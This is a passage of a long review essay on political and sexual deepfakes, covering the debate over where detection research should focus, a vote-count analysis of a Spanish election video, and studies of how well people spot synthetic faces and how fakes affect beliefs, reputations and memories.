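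Livernoche and colleagues also describe most of the synthetic images as harmless or non-political, but by their own count those two categories total 49.4%. They checked their labels for authors' politics by hand but report no such check on the labels for purpose, so the exact share matters less than the finding that a large part of the material was memes, illustrations and edited logos. Their study also excludes Facebook, where fraudsters ran fake videos of Mark Carney during the same campaign.

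### Did the feared political threat arrive?

The World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the two years from 2024, a year when the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union held elections. Raza argues that the predicted catastrophe did not happen, because nobody has documented a case in which a deepfake video decided any of those elections. Deepfakes did circulate, including one that recreated Indonesia's long-dead dictator Suharto and spread widely before users and journalists identified it. Raza limits the claim to video, the medium for which researchers had built most of their detectors. The fakes people most often cite as having affected an election were audio: a 2023 recording in Slovakia and calls imitating Joe Biden in New Hampshire.

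Detection research has not focused on the areas where deepfakes do the most harm. In the count described earlier, 71% of detection papers are about video of public figures, while just two papers in total cover sexual images made by peers, live impersonation and fakes that spread through private messages. The annual number of papers about public figures grew about thirtyfold between 2017–18 and 2025, far more slowly than the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated abuse videos. Complaints to the FBI that mention synthetic media have risen more than tenfold. Raza partly blames the news, because one fake of a head of state brings international coverage, hearings and funding calls, while thousands of sexual images appear as one number in an annual report.

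These growth rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because papers, videos and complaints are different units, and a count that starts at 13 can multiply enormously without showing how much research the subject deserves. The near absence of papers on the harms with the most known victims is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on the choice of units.

But Raza judges sexual images by how many people they harmed, and political videos by whether one of them decided an election. By the second standard, hardly any campaign material has ever done harm, including ordinary lies. A fair comparison would count the people whom political deepfakes misled or misrepresented, but no source does. Such a count would very probably still show that sexual images harmed more people, but it would show that political deepfakes harmed some too.

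Raza answers three arguments for leaving research as it is or moving it elsewhere, including the argument that a detector good enough for the best fake of a president will also handle cruder fakes. Raza replies that detectors already lose accuracy when they move between collections of public figures, and that there is almost no evidence that they work on other threats. The detectors that did well on wholly synthetic pictures but badly on small edits support this reply.

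Some also argue that researchers should give up on detection and build systems that prove where genuine footage came from. Raza accepts using such systems alongside detection but points out that a parent can't use them to check whether the voice on the telephone is their daughter's. They would also have added little in Spain, where everyone knew which party had made the video.

Others say that these harms are social problems, which platforms, schools and the police should handle. Raza responds that technology has to be part of the answer because cheap tools have greatly increased the scale of abuse and fraud. This argument is convincing for altered photographs of classmates, but less so for official campaign videos, because the dispute in Spain was about what a party can decently do, and a detector can't settle that.

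The objection Raza takes most seriously is that the catastrophe may not have happened yet. Raza replies that a possible future harm doesn't justify neglecting a present one. That is good advice on where to assign the next researcher, but it doesn't show that the threat has passed. In the two years since 2024, a major European party and a nominee for the US Senate have both used synthetic copies of opponents in their official campaigns. This is more open than the covert operation researchers prepared for, and their detectors are of little use against it.

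Another objection is that the research itself prevented the disaster. Raza answers that people, not software, caught the known fakes, that platforms' reports on 2024 show no detection on the necessary scale, and that nobody has produced a list of dangerous videos that detectors stopped. The first two points are strong. The third is weaker, because platforms would rarely publish such evidence. A more plausible version of the objection is that years of warnings may have made journalists and voters quicker to suspect a fake. Raza's evidence is about detectors, so it doesn't rule that out.

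### Why an unchanged result does not mean no harm

The Spanish election allows a rough test of how much a single video could have done. Preliminary results, with about 90% of the votes counted, gave the People's Party 32.5% and the Socialists 28.9%, according to Xinhua's *Spain's right-wing parties secure majority of lower house seats* (2026). With 38.61 million eligible voters and a turnout of 79.6%, about 30.7 million people voted, so the gap of 3.6 points is about 1.1 million votes. A voter who switches from one party to the other changes the gap by two votes. For the video to have created the whole gap by such switches, it would have had to convert

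1,100,000 / 2 = 550,000 voters

To put the People's Party in first place, the video would have needed to convert more than one viewer in four, if each of the 2 million views in the first days was a different voter. Later views and news coverage would have widened the audience, but even with 6 million viewers, it would have needed to convert about one in eleven. It almost certainly did not change which party came first. Most polls had already predicted that the People's Party would win and would need the far-right party Vox to govern, which is what happened.

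By the same calculation, if two candidates finish 0.2 percentage points apart, one voter in a thousand switching to the runner-up would produce a tie. No opinion poll can detect a change that small, let alone trace it to one video among hundreds of advertisements. Experiments can measure how a fake affects the people who watch it, but not how many votes it changed in a real campaign. The lack of a documented case in which a fake changed a result is therefore good evidence against large effects, but almost no evidence against small ones.

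Election results also don't measure harm to the people depicted, which can occur without changing any votes. Gómez and Zapatero deny what the altered videos showed them confessing to, and both can expect to keep answering for lines that a rival party wrote. Bariach and colleagues would call this illocutionary harm, since it forces someone to speak. Connolly suffered it too when she had to spend part of the last days of her campaign assuring voters that she was still a candidate.

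The judge who rejected Gómez's complaint found no harassment or humiliation (Público, *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP*, 2026) and noted that she had kept taking part in the Socialist campaign (Rodríguez Corchado, *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*, 2026). Her continued campaigning may be a sound basis for deciding that no crime took place, but it is weak evidence of how she felt, because someone whose husband is fighting an election has strong reasons to keep appearing in public.

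Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that people can keep negative feelings about a public figure after watching a video they know is synthetic. If so, the confessions could have damaged their targets even if everyone could see through them, as Sémper said.

The Ukrainian videos were apparently meant to weaken support for the war. They could harm soldiers and families, among others, who might believe that their own representatives had given up. Vote counts would not show this harm, so a study of only whether deepfakes have decided an election would miss it.

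## Whether viewers can tell an altered face from a real one

Psychologists test whether people can spot deepfakes by showing them a mixture of real and fake faces and asking which is which. Most report the share of correct answers, which is typically a little above the 50% that guessing would produce. That share depends on how well people can see the difference, but also on how readily they say "fake" and how many fakes the researchers included.

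### How to measure detection

When a viewer calls an item fake, the answer is a hit if the item is fake and a false alarm if it is real. Someone who calls everything real has no hits and no false alarms. That person scores 50% when half the items are fake, and would score 99% on a website where one video in 100 is fake.

Sensitivity (d′, read "d-prime") corrects for this by comparing the two rates:

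d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For a viewer who flags 60% of fake videos and 40% of real ones,

d′ = 0.253 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.51

A more suspicious viewer who flags 75% of the fakes and 57% of the real videos has almost the same d′, because the extra hits come with extra false alarms. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer can't tell fake from real, and a negative d′ means that the fakes look more real to the viewer than the real items do.

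Even a viewer with some sensitivity will mostly suspect the wrong videos if fakes are rare. Suppose 100 videos in 10,000 are fake. The viewer who flags 60% of fakes and 40% of real videos will flag 60 fakes and 3,960 real ones, so the share of flagged videos that are fake is

60 / (60 + 3,960) ≈ 1.5%

If 6% of the items are fake, roughly the share of synthetic images in the Canadian election data, the figure rises to about 9%. On a message board devoted to deepfakes, nearly every suspicion would be right. How much people should trust their suspicions therefore depends heavily on where they are looking.

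### What the pooled studies found

The largest summary is the meta-analysis *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), which also circulated as *As good as chance*. It statistically pools the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

| Medium | Correct answers | Interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% | 26 |
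| Images | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so the pooled results don't establish whether people do better than guessing. The interval for video, from 48% to 67%, is also consistent with a modest ability. Diel and colleagues estimate that people have only a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. That figure is below 50% while the overall figure is above it, as one would expect if people tend to answer "real" when unsure.

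Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces with 13,197 participants. They found an average accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people perform above chance and judge real faces more accurately than fake ones. Their average is within a percentage point of the earlier one, so the two teams disagree mainly about whether the small advantage over chance is statistically significant. Accuracy this low is not much use to someone judging a single photograph.

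Results differed widely between the studies behind both averages. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies published up to December 2023 and found that accuracy and measures varied too much for easy comparison. The pooled studies mostly tested fakes that are now old. Diel and colleagues finished their search for studies in October 2024, before the image editors that people used on X in 2026 existed.

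### Tests with newer generators

Newer generators have not made the results more consistent. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make portraits of invented people to match 96 real photographs, and showed a mixture to 110 participants. 43% of the answers were correct, which is worse than guessing. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) used portraits from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, and took their real photographs from the same public collection as the first study. Their 1,664 participants got 85.2% right.

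Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each synthetic portrait to match its real counterpart, which may well remove the painting-like look and odd texture that Kim and Kim's participants often relied on. Two thirds of the portraits in Kim and Kim's pool were synthetic, so a participant who answered "AI" every time could expect to score about 67%. Their participants had also chosen to take an online test that ended with a score, which may have attracted people who are good at it. The two teams also used different versions of ChatGPT's image software. Still, an 85% score is far too high for guessing, and it shows that many people could recognise the unretouched output of two leading generators in the second half of 2025.

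Other experiments fall between these extremes. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 people aged 18 to 30 saw portraits from Adobe Firefly for 2.75 seconds each and answered correctly 65.5% of the time. *What you see is not what you get anymore* reports a study of 50,444 participants, who were correct on 76% of synthetic photographs of people and 74% of authentic ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants did only slightly better than chance on portraits, although they probably knew more about AI than most people.

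Videos give viewers more clues than still images do. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it drew on the same pool of American students for both media. In the study, 2,203 students rated still portraits and 1,901 rated ten-second videos of strangers talking. The stills came from StyleGAN2, an older generator of invented faces, and the videos from a 2020 collection made largely with face swaps. For a real and a fake item picked at random, the real one had the higher rating 53% of the time for stills and 67% for videos.

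Tests of newer videos use scenes more often than faces. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found that viewers were correct 60% of the time about historical, film and nature clips. Half of the clips were made with Google's Veo 3 and two other systems. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) collected three judgements on each of 16,038 generated and 1,812 real videos of crises. Chen and Goh (2026) tested altered faces in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. Each of their 195 participants, all aged 21 to 40, judged four videos of public figures speaking, two of which were deepfakes from YouTube and similar sites.

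| Study | Fakes | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT portraits, adjusted to match photographs | 20% | 38% | −0.50 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | StyleGAN2 portraits | 31% | 33% | −0.1 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Older altered videos of strangers | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |
| Ivory and colleagues | Firefly portraits | 57% | 26% | 0.85 |
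| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Generated videos of crises | 60% | 23% | 1.0 |
| Chen and Goh | Deepfake videos of public figures | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |

Kramer et al. and Ivory et al. averaged d′ over their participants, while the other values were calculated from the percentages. The percentage of real faces that viewers accept is misleading on its own. The students who rated StyleGAN2 portraits accepted 67% of the real faces, but they also accepted 69% of the fake ones.

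All the portraits in the table show people who don't exist. The results apply only indirectly to altered photographs of real people, because those keep much of the genuine picture.

### What viewers rely on in a political speech

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. The experiments used 32 short speeches, half of them real speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. For the other half, the researchers wrote a false script, had an impressionist read it, and used software to fit the president's lips to the recording. Some scripts matched the president's known views and others contradicted them.

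In the first experiment, 501 people judged whether the speeches were real in different forms, knowing that half were fake and learning the right answer after each one. They were right about 57% of transcripts, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio recordings and 86% of videos with sound. With only the words, they did little better than guessing. They relied far more on how the president spoke than on what he said, and the voice helped more than the face.

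The quality of the voice therefore matters. In another experiment, participants identified 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but 72% of those with a synthetic one. When 1,006 people judged speeches in which every fake had a synthetic voice, accuracy was 58% for transcripts and 74% for videos with sound. The advantage of video over text was 16 points, compared with 29 in the first experiment. These participants also received no feedback, which may explain part of the drop. The synthetic voices date from about 2023, and better ones would probably shrink the advantage further.

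A convincing face can also make a false voice more believable. Groh and colleagues combined genuine footage with either the president's own voice or an actor's reading of the same words. Half the voices belonged to actors. Participants attributed 55% of the audio-only recordings to an actor, but 45% of those with video.

People also adjusted poorly to the proportion of fakes they saw. Groh and colleagues showed some participants a set of speeches in which 20% were fake and others a set in which 80% were, without telling them the proportion. Those who saw mostly fakes were slightly less likely to call any given speech fake, perhaps because they could not believe that so many were. All these results concern two of the most recorded men in the world, facing the camera, so they probably overstate how well people would spot a fake of a local councillor.

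### Familiarity, screens and confidence

People who know a face well may notice when it looks slightly wrong, or they may excuse the difference because they are used to seeing the face in different lights and at different ages. Kramer and colleagues tested whether familiarity helps, using 115 participants and portraits of 100 celebrities, and concluded that viewers could not tell the synthetic pictures from real photographs.

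In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people silent clips of celebrities and of actors the participants had only just been introduced to. Familiarity seems to have made people more likely to judge a clip genuine, without making them worse at telling altered clips from genuine ones. Participants accepted 31.9% of the altered celebrity clips and 20.4% of the altered actor clips, but they wrongly rejected only 9.6% of the genuine celebrity clips, against 28.2% for the actors. Those rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell the two kinds of clip apart, of about 1.8 for celebrities and 1.4 for the actors. The comparison is rough because there were only three actors.

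An exceptional memory for faces helps viewers only a little in spotting synthetic ones. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports that people with this ability caught 41% of synthetic faces, compared with about 30% for ordinary viewers. Their d′, a measure of how well they told synthetic faces from real ones, was almost exactly 0, which is no better than guessing. Ordinary viewers scored roughly −0.5, which is worse than guessing.

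Groh and colleagues cite research in which people were better at separating true news headlines from false ones when the news suited their politics, but also believed more of it. There is little direct evidence on altered faces, but if the same holds for video, a partisan could score well on a detection test and still accept many fakes that flatter their own side.

Kim and Kim found that people using a computer scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people using a phone. Accuracy also fell with age, by about 18 points over a 30-year increase in age on phones and 7 points on computers. Participants chose their own device, so screen size may not fully explain the difference between devices. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (*The More Attractive the More Real?*, 2026) also found lower accuracy among older adults, and found that people were more likely to judge attractive faces as real,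 whether or not they were.

Viewers' confidence is a weak guide to whether they are right. Chen and Goh's participants were right more often about real videos than about fakes, but were equally confident about both, at about 3.6 out of 5. Ivory and colleagues found confidence slightly more informative for faces. When they compared a right and a wrong answer from the same participant, the right one had the higher confidence about 59% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For voices, the figure was 48%. Overconfidence may also help fakes spread. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) links it to a greater intention to share videos, in a test that included clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3. Overconfident people may see no reason to check a video before sharing it, but an association can't show that this is the cause.

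### What viewers look at, and what their brains register

Chen and Goh asked participants to tick the clues they had used for each video. When people relied on the speaker's appearance, such as irregularities in the face, they were right about 84% of the fakes and 78% of the real videos. When they relied on the voice, they were right about 69% of the fakes and 81% of the real videos. Production quality was the worst clue, because a genuine clip may be blurred and a synthetic one sharp. People who used it were right less than half the time and tended to be overconfident.

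Using more kinds of clue seemed to help people recognise real videos but did not help them catch fakes. These findings rest on only 20 videos, and people may tick a plausible reason after making a decision they can't explain. In the portrait studies, texture and skin were the useful signs. In Kim and Kim's study, phone users who mentioned texture scored 4 points higher than those who didn't, after allowing for age, sex and other clues. Ivory and colleagues found that people who paid attention to smooth skin tended to give better answers.

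Some researchers have looked for signs that the brain or eyes register a fake even when the person doesn't. Arisoy and colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) in 20 people and eye movements in 24. Neither differed reliably between real and altered clips. Participants looked longer at clips they went on to judge fake, but this was equally true of real clips they misjudged.

The title of their paper overstates what the experiment showed. About 81% of participants' answers were correct, but that figure includes answers about genuine footage of lookalikes, whom people found easy to reject. Participants judged whether the person on screen was, for example, Barack Obama, not whether the clip was fake. A viewer who recognises a deepfake of Obama could reasonably answer yes or no. The team averaged brain activity over whole seconds, so they could have missed a brief reaction,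 and 20 people are too few to reveal a small difference. Most of the fakes came from a collection published in 2020.

In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find a difference using brain scans that track blood flow. They recruited 156 younger and older adults and analysed scans from 126. Participants rated fake faces as more real than real ones, and this tendency was stronger in older adults. The anterior insula, a region that responds to untrustworthy faces among other things, was less active when people looked at fakes. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a missing warning signal. But activity was also lower for any face that people rated as more real, so the scans can't show whether the lower activity caused the mistake or just accompanied it.

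These faces came from StyleGAN2, which tends to produce average-looking people, and the researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws. But Ivory and colleagues found that participants judged Firefly portraits real less often than real photographs. Synthetic faces may therefore look "more real than real" only with particular generators and selections of pictures.

### Would people do better or worse outside the laboratory?

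Participants in most of these experiments know that some of the faces are fake, but ordinary viewers get no such warning. Ivory and colleagues think laboratory results may therefore understate how readily people accept fakes.

The last experiment by Groh and colleagues supports this. They asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech, without mentioning fakes. Participants voiced suspicion of 32.4% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, not far below what a 74% score implies when people know to look for fakes. Without a prompt, people apparently still noticed much of the difference but needed stronger evidence before they mentioned it. They were also paying more attention than people do when scrolling, because they had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write about it. At these rates, if one video in 100 were fake, only about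 5% of suspicions would be correct.

Viewers can also distrust a video without deciding that it is fake. In three experiments with 333 to 365 participants each, people watched a lecture about viruses and said how believable it was (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026, *Is Seeing Believing?*). Visible deepfake flaws made the lecture less credible, but so did a ghostly double image that the researchers added to the genuine recording. People seem to distrust a video that looks wrong for any reason, which doesn't protect them against a polished fake. The deepfakes dated from 2023 and were low-resolution, so current ones would probably cause less distrust.

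The effect of viewing time is less clear. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* reports that people needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance, and predicts worse results at scrolling speed. Yet Ivory and colleagues' participants scored 65.5% after less than three seconds. A quick look may be enough when a generator leaves an obvious sign such as waxy skin, while more realistic images require a longer search.

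Several teams, however, discarded flawed pictures before testing, so their participants saw fakes that were harder to spot than a random sample from the same generator would be. But people who want to deceive also discard their failures, so carefully selected fakes may fairly represent what they publish.

Outside the laboratory, people can also judge an image by its caption, its source and other people's replies. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), which examines a Reddit forum where members check images together, notes that laboratory studies usually give people a fixed set of items and an explicit task. Members of a group can search for the original, and one of them may recognise the place. But context can also deceive. Many people would treat a broadcaster's look or an official government account as a reason to believe a picture. The Connolly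 bulletin had the first, and the White House's altered arrest photograph had the second.

People probably notice a plausible fake on their own less often than laboratory scores suggest, especially when it comes from a trusted account. But a crowd may expose a fake of someone famous more often than those scores suggest, because its members can compare it with other footage.

Viewers can rarely make that comparison for a private person, because most of them have never seen her face or heard her voice. People who know her are better able to judge a talking video, but a colleague who recognises her face in a sexualised edit has no way to check whether the body is hers. None of the experiments above tested photographs of real strangers edited by typed request, so viewers' accuracy with the kind of picture that Grok produced is still unknown.

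## What altered faces do to beliefs, memories and reputations

Detection tests measure how often viewers mistake a fake for a real recording, but a viewer can spot a fake and still think less of the person in it. Someone who watched the Spanish confession video might believe that José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero really talked about hiding jewellery. She might also like him less, turn against his party's policies, or remember months later seeing him confess on the news. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and a result on one does not reliably predict the others.

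### Videos that viewers doubted

For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them at the start, two days later, and three days after that. They randomly assigned participants to watch either a genuine political address or an altered one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, delivered an anti-immigrant monologue about protecting Dutch traditions. Voice actors imitated both politicians.

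In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that viewers in both countries found the altered videos far less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Their broader political views did not change, and Americans who saw the Pelosi video did not start to support the riot. Petrova gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it is unclear how far ratings fell.

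Ratings of Pelosi dropped most among people who had supported her. People who already disliked her had rated her so low that their ratings had little room to fall, so the larger drop among supporters doesn't mean that they are more gullible.

Petrova's headline implies that the videos affected people who knew they were fake. Averages alone can't show this, because low average belief may hide a minority who believed the video completely. Suppose 20% of viewers believed it and took two points off Pelosi's rating, while the other 80% took off nothing. The average would fall by

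0.20 × 2 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.4 points

even though no doubter had changed their mind about her.

Two other results from the same experiments count against this explanation. American participants who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, but found the video no more believable. Other participants read a fact-check straight after the video that refuted its statements point by point. They believed the video less than people who had not read one, but the damage to the politicians' reputations remained. If believers had caused the whole drop, fewer believers should have meant a smaller drop. Some people may have kept the bad impression after they stopped believing the video, an effect psychologists call continued influence.

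Emotion may explain how this happens. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, pooled 24 experiments with 20,685 participants and found that deepfakes heighten viewers' emotions. A viewer disgusted by a speech may direct that disgust at the speaker before realizing the speech is false.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested how much the wording matters, using altered videos of a prominent Democrat and 1,187 participants in the same two countries. Viewers found a plausible fake much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. This suggests that a fake can do harm without being believed, but less strongly than the fact-check result does, because an outrageous remark also lowers the politician's rating more among those who believe it. For example, if 60% of viewers believe a mild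 remark and each lower their rating by half a point, the average falls by 0.3, but if 20% believe an outrageous one and each lower their rating by two points, it falls by 0.4.

People can distrust a recording and still believe what it claims. *Beyond Credibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which 802 people saw a deepfake, a cruder edit or a genuine video with a false caption, all conveying the same false message about the same politician. Participants rated the deepfake and the cruder edit as not very credible, but both left them with a false belief. The deepfake also lowered their opinion of the politician. In the Spanish case, a viewer could dismiss the video as an obvious fake and still assume that the story about the jewellery had some truth to it.

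Evidence is mixed on whether seeing a deepfake again makes people more likely to believe it. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* describes a study of 8,070 people in eight countries. Those who had already seen a viral deepfake of Kim Kardashian were more likely to believe its claim when they saw it again. In the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, a second viewing of the Pelosi deepfake did not increase belief. Their result is more reliable, at least for claims as outlandish as those they tested, because they chose at random who would watch twice. The Singapore team did not control who had seen the Kardashian video beforehand, and people who had seen it may follow accounts that pass such clips off as real, or may be more inclined to believe what they see online.

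Most of the harm to Pelosi's and Buma's reputations had faded by the last survey, five days after the first. Political advertisements also tend to have small, short-lived effects, so deepfakes may not be unusual in this respect. But an effect that lasts two days is long enough to matter if the fake appears on the eve of a vote. A real campaign could also keep showing the clip, and repeated showings made the damage worse in the American experiment.

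The experiments probably understate how many people would believe a good fake today. The videos had small visual glitches, attentive viewers could notice the actors' voices, and the words contradicted what the public knew about the speakers. It is harder to say whether a better fake would do more harm to reputations. To be believed, a fake statement has to sound like something the politician would say, which gives supporters less reason to be angry.

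### When a fact-check repairs a reputation

In an experiment with 2,085 participants, Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed people fake evidence that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos made viewers less willing to vote for the politician and worsened their attitudes and emotions. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced this damage and in some cases removed it.

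The results may disagree because the two sets of fakes caused dislike in different ways. Someone who dislikes a politician for taking a bribe loses that reason on learning that there was no bribe. Most people who watched the fake of Pelosi praising the rioters already doubted that she had praised them, so the fact-check had little false belief to correct. If this explanation is right, fact-checks repair reputations best after a convincing fake and worst after an absurd one. Neither experiment tested this directly, and they differed in other ways too, so it remains a guess that fits both results.

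Hameleers and colleagues also gave some participants advice before the video on how to question news sources and spot fabricated stories, but it made almost no difference. More specific teaching can work better, at least for recognising fakes. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five kinds of short lesson on 1,200 Americans, including examples of common flaws and practice with feedback. The lessons improved recognition of synthetic images by up to 13 percentage points without making people distrust real ones. But Pelosi's viewers could already recognise the fake, so teaching people to spot fakes better might do little for the person in the video.

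### Whether video adds anything to the lie

Much of the worry about deepfakes rests on the idea that people believe what they see more readily than what they read. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) tested this in autumn 2020 with an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination that year. A representative sample of 5,724 Americans viewed an imitation Facebook feed. Some saw the scandal as a deepfake video, an audio recording, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing false.

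The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 950 people, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference between any two groups. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for video but not a small one. The video also made people dislike Warren more, but not significantly more than the audio, the text or the attack advertisement did.

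Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured belief and persuasion separately and used a much wider range of material: 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, all genuine. For each message, they randomly assigned participants, 7,609 Americans in all, to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, participants said whether they believed he had really said it and whether they agreed with him.

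People who watched a clip were more confident that the events in it had happened than people who read the transcript, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the Covid clips. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.26 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the group to a point above about 60% of it. Video changed attitudes more than the transcript did by only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which would move the same person above 53% or 54% of the group. Across all 72 clips, video's largest advantage in changing attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief.

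These results don't show that video is harmless. Text changed attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with no message, so video roughly doubled a small effect. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News in *Is watching believing?* that video may also catch the attention of people who would scroll past text. That advantage may matter more online than video's added persuasiveness, but the experiment could not measure it because every participant was shown the message. Genuine clips are also an imperfect stand-in for deepfakes, because they have no visible flaws and mostly show people saying what viewers would expect.

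Video mattered more in other experiments. Dan found that videos caused substantial harm and text-only fakes did not. Crude edits did as much damage as deepfakes, so the use of video seems to have mattered more there than the use of machine learning. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate with no special training to make the most convincing deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. The fakes spread invented scandals about two Irish politicians, Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Of the participants who read a scandal as text, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% of those who got it as audio or video. The figure was 25% for a video from a paid service.

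The effect on voting intentions was much less consistent. The fakes made the 443 participants less willing to vote for Harris but had no effect for McDonald. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that willingness to vote for Harris fell by 23% after the paid-service video and by 31% after the audio alone, the largest drop in that article. The abstract of the paper by Murphy and colleagues, which is the safer source, gives the largest drop as 20%. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the deepfakes were not consistently more effective than simple text.

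| Experiment | Outcome | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | Believing an invented scandal | 42% | 42% |
| Murphy and colleagues | Remembering an invented event | 6% | 14%, or 25% with a paid service |
| Dan | Harm to a politician's reputation | None of note | Substantial |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Agreeing with the message of a genuine clip | 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations more than with no message | A further 0.08 to 0.11 |

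The topic of a false story may explain part of the disagreement. Hameleers and van der Meer (*Beyond textual disinformation*, 2026) gave 982 Americans false stories as text, AI-generated images or video. Participants found the three formats equally credible for stories about the disappearance of flight MH370, but not for stories about the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Readers may expect footage of a war that is filmed every day, but not of an aircraft that vanished.

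Earlier studies had given reasons to doubt that deepfakes are unusually persuasive. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed a British sample of 2,005 people one of three cuts of a well-known Barack Obama deepfake (Chadwick describes the design in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*). They found no evidence that the deceptive cuts misled people, though many were left unsure what was true. In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, Dobber and colleagues found that a deepfake worked better when a campaign targeted people with particular characteristics, but for a much smaller group than they had expected.

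Attitudes to video and text may also be changing. The International Panel on the Information Environment's *New Synthesis Report*, which draws on 24 publications with 33,801 participants, reports that people in more recent studies are more sceptical of visual fakes and find AI-written text more credible. Results from 2020 and 2021 could therefore overstate video's advantage over text, even though fake videos have since improved.

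### Remembering what never happened

A false memory can do harm after the person has forgotten where it came from, because someone who remembers watching a politician confess has no reason to check the source. Murphy and colleagues' figure of 25% is therefore worrying, but it is higher than the rest of the evidence would suggest. *Deepfake false memories*, an earlier pair of experiments with 682 participants, compared text, text with a photograph, and text with a deepfake video. Some participants reported false memories after the deepfakes, but the videos did not consistently produce more of them than the other formats. The Journal reports a similar result from a University College Cork study of more than 2,000 people.

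Lero's *Deepfake videos prompt false memories of films in half of participants* reports a much higher rate for invented film remakes, including one of Indiana Jones. On average, 49% of participants believed that each remake was real, and many remembered it as better than the original. Written descriptions worked about as well as deepfakes. A remake of a famous film is plausible and believing in it harms nobody, so we can infer little from this figure about how many people would remember an invented crime.

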